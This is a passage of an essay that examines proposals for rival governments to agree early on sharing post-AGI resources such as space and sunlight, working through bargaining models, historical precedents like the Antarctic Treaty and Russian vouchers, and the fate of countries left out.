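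Moorhouse's proof that both rivals should sign early assumes that they agree on the odds, but two governments with secret AI programmes may well disagree. Tomasik says a movement that expects to grow is like a company that refuses a buyout in the hope of a better price. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Even a known deadline might not make rivals sign early. Yildiz finds in *Bargaining with Optimism* (2011) that when a deadline is near, optimistic bargainers wait until just before it to agree. Rivals in an AI race will not know when one of them will become unbeatable, so they could easily miss their last chance to agree.

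### If nobody would win outright, or five could

Moorhouse assumes that, without a deal, one side is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If there is instead an even chance that neither does, and both then expand side by side to 5,000 units each, the gain from a deal is still 86 per cent, assuming the two sides are otherwise equally likely to win. If the chance of a draw is 90 per cent, the gain is 32 per cent, because avoiding even a 5 per cent risk of ending up with almost nothing is worth a lot. A government that does not believe in decisive advantages would see nothing to insure against, and its rival's efforts to convince it might sound like a threat.

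Five equal rivals have even more to gain from agreeing on shares than two do. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth only about 6 guaranteed units, while an equal split gives each 2,000. But nearly all of this gain depends on everybody signing. If only two of the five agreed to split their winnings equally, each would have a 40 per cent chance of 5,000 units, which is worth about 30. Each additional party can also hold out for better terms.

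Three of the five could instead combine to take everything, which would give them 3,333 units each. With logarithmic values, they would do this only if they were more than 94 per cent sure of beating the other two. With linear values, 60 per cent would be enough, which is the chance three of five equal rivals would have if only numbers mattered. Rivals who are more cautious about losing therefore make a large agreement much more stable, as well as more valuable.

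### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became immensely rich. Moorhouse uses this as a warning about private trade in claims to future resources.

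Governments could make similar mistakes. A treaty that gave A the inner orbits around the Sun and B the outer ones might look like an even split to diplomats who had not considered that A could block B's sunlight. Officials might also depend on AI advisers whose reasoning they could not follow.

Moorhouse suggests that the parties could let a future AI model, chosen by a method they agree on now, cancel a deal that was a mistake given what people could have known when they signed it. The model would have to tell a real mistake from bad luck, which is difficult because the side that had fallen behind would always call the deal a mistake. Cancelling the deal would also mean asking the leader to give up its winnings.

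A simpler protection is to limit how much anyone can sign away. Moorhouse proposes this for individuals, with 10 per cent as an example, but it could also benefit states. Suppose A and B agree to split only a tenth of the resources evenly, so that each is sure of 500 units, and race for the other 9,000. At even odds, each side's position is then worth about 2,180 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for a race without a deal and 5,000 for an even split of everything. Agreeing on a tenth of the resources therefore secures more than two-fifths of the gain from splitting everything. The winner would also have less reason to break its word, because it would give up only 5 per cent of what it could take.

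Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse's shorter version of the argument, proposed ways to avoid signing early. One suggested that some agents could work out afterwards which deal they would have made and then honour it, like an insurer paying for burned-down houses whose owners never bought a policy. The same reader doubted that every party would be capable of this in time, and a defeated government could not enforce it. Another reader would rather have the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely. That would also prolong the uncertainty about who will come out ahead, which gives both sides a reason to share.

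### Countries that are not at the table

Moorhouse argues that, in general, voluntary deals benefit everyone who signs and harm nobody else. A deal between two powers to divide the Sun is different, because the Sun does not belong to them. China and the United States have about a fifth of the world's people. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the newly explored lands outside Europe between them. The people who lived there had no say, and France and England later ignored the line.

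A country with no chance of winning the race has nothing to threaten the two powers with. Tomasik accepts this, writing that bargains weight people by their power and that "there seems no way around it". Moorhouse compares early deals to the economist John Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which people choose how to organise society without knowing their place in it and therefore care about everyone's welfare. But only countries that might win are uncertain in this way, because the rest already know they won't.

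A deal between the two leading powers might weaken other countries. While the two compete, each needs chips, minerals and allies, and countries that help can ask for a share in return. Once the powers have settled, they need that help less. But if one power won outright, other countries would depend on a single government. Moorhouse thinks even two different systems would be better than one, because people could compare them and perhaps move between them.

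Powers with logarithmic values would lose little by being generous. If together they kept only a fifth of the total and gave the rest to everyone else, each would have 1,000 units, ten times what it would need to prefer the deal to an even race. Giving outsiders a fifth would be as bad for each power as a 2.4-percentage-point fall in its chance of winning. They might do it out of fairness, or because other nuclear states that expected to get nothing could attack while they still had the chance. *Law-Following AI 3* mentions a more modest bargain, in which states give up developing military AI in return for security assurances from those that continue. The assurances would need to include a share of space, since a country can be safe on Earth and still be shut out of the rest of the solar system.

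### Sharing in stages

Rivals who do not trust their own judgement could agree on a little at a time. Moorhouse suggests a first deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within, say, twenty years, with a promise to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. The precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years. According to Moorhouse, this was partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and the provision arguably made the treaty possible.

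Antarctica was an easier case in two ways. The treaty did not lapse after thirty years, so a country that disliked the review could keep the old terms. And no signatory could have dominated the others by seizing the continent. In space, twenty years of industrial growth could easily produce a leader, and that leader would set the terms of the next stage.

Suppose A and B share everything equally for now but have to renegotiate once one of them, equally likely to be either, has become a 99 per cent favourite. The favourite then gets 9,560 units and the other gets 440. At the start, this prospect is worth about as much to each as a guaranteed 2,050 units, which is less than half the value of a permanent even split but still far more than the race.

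Moorhouse expects that as a temporary deal neared its end, both sides might start racing to be in the strongest position when it ran out, and that the deal could unravel. If A expects B to start racing in the last year, A has a reason to start the year before, and B can reason in the same way. Going by Yildiz's work on deadlines, optimistic negotiators would probably put off agreeing new terms until the end, when the race had already begun.

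The rivals could avoid this by agreeing that the old shares continue until both accept new ones. A rival that pulled ahead would then get better terms only if it was ready to break the agreement. But a mistake in the first deal would last as long as it suited one side.

The rivals could also make a small part of the deal permanent and renegotiate the rest. If each side kept its guaranteed 500 units whatever happened, they could later correct a mistake about the other 9,000, and a failed negotiation would not leave anyone with almost nothing. The guaranteed share would have to be sunlight or material that its owner could use without the leader's permission.
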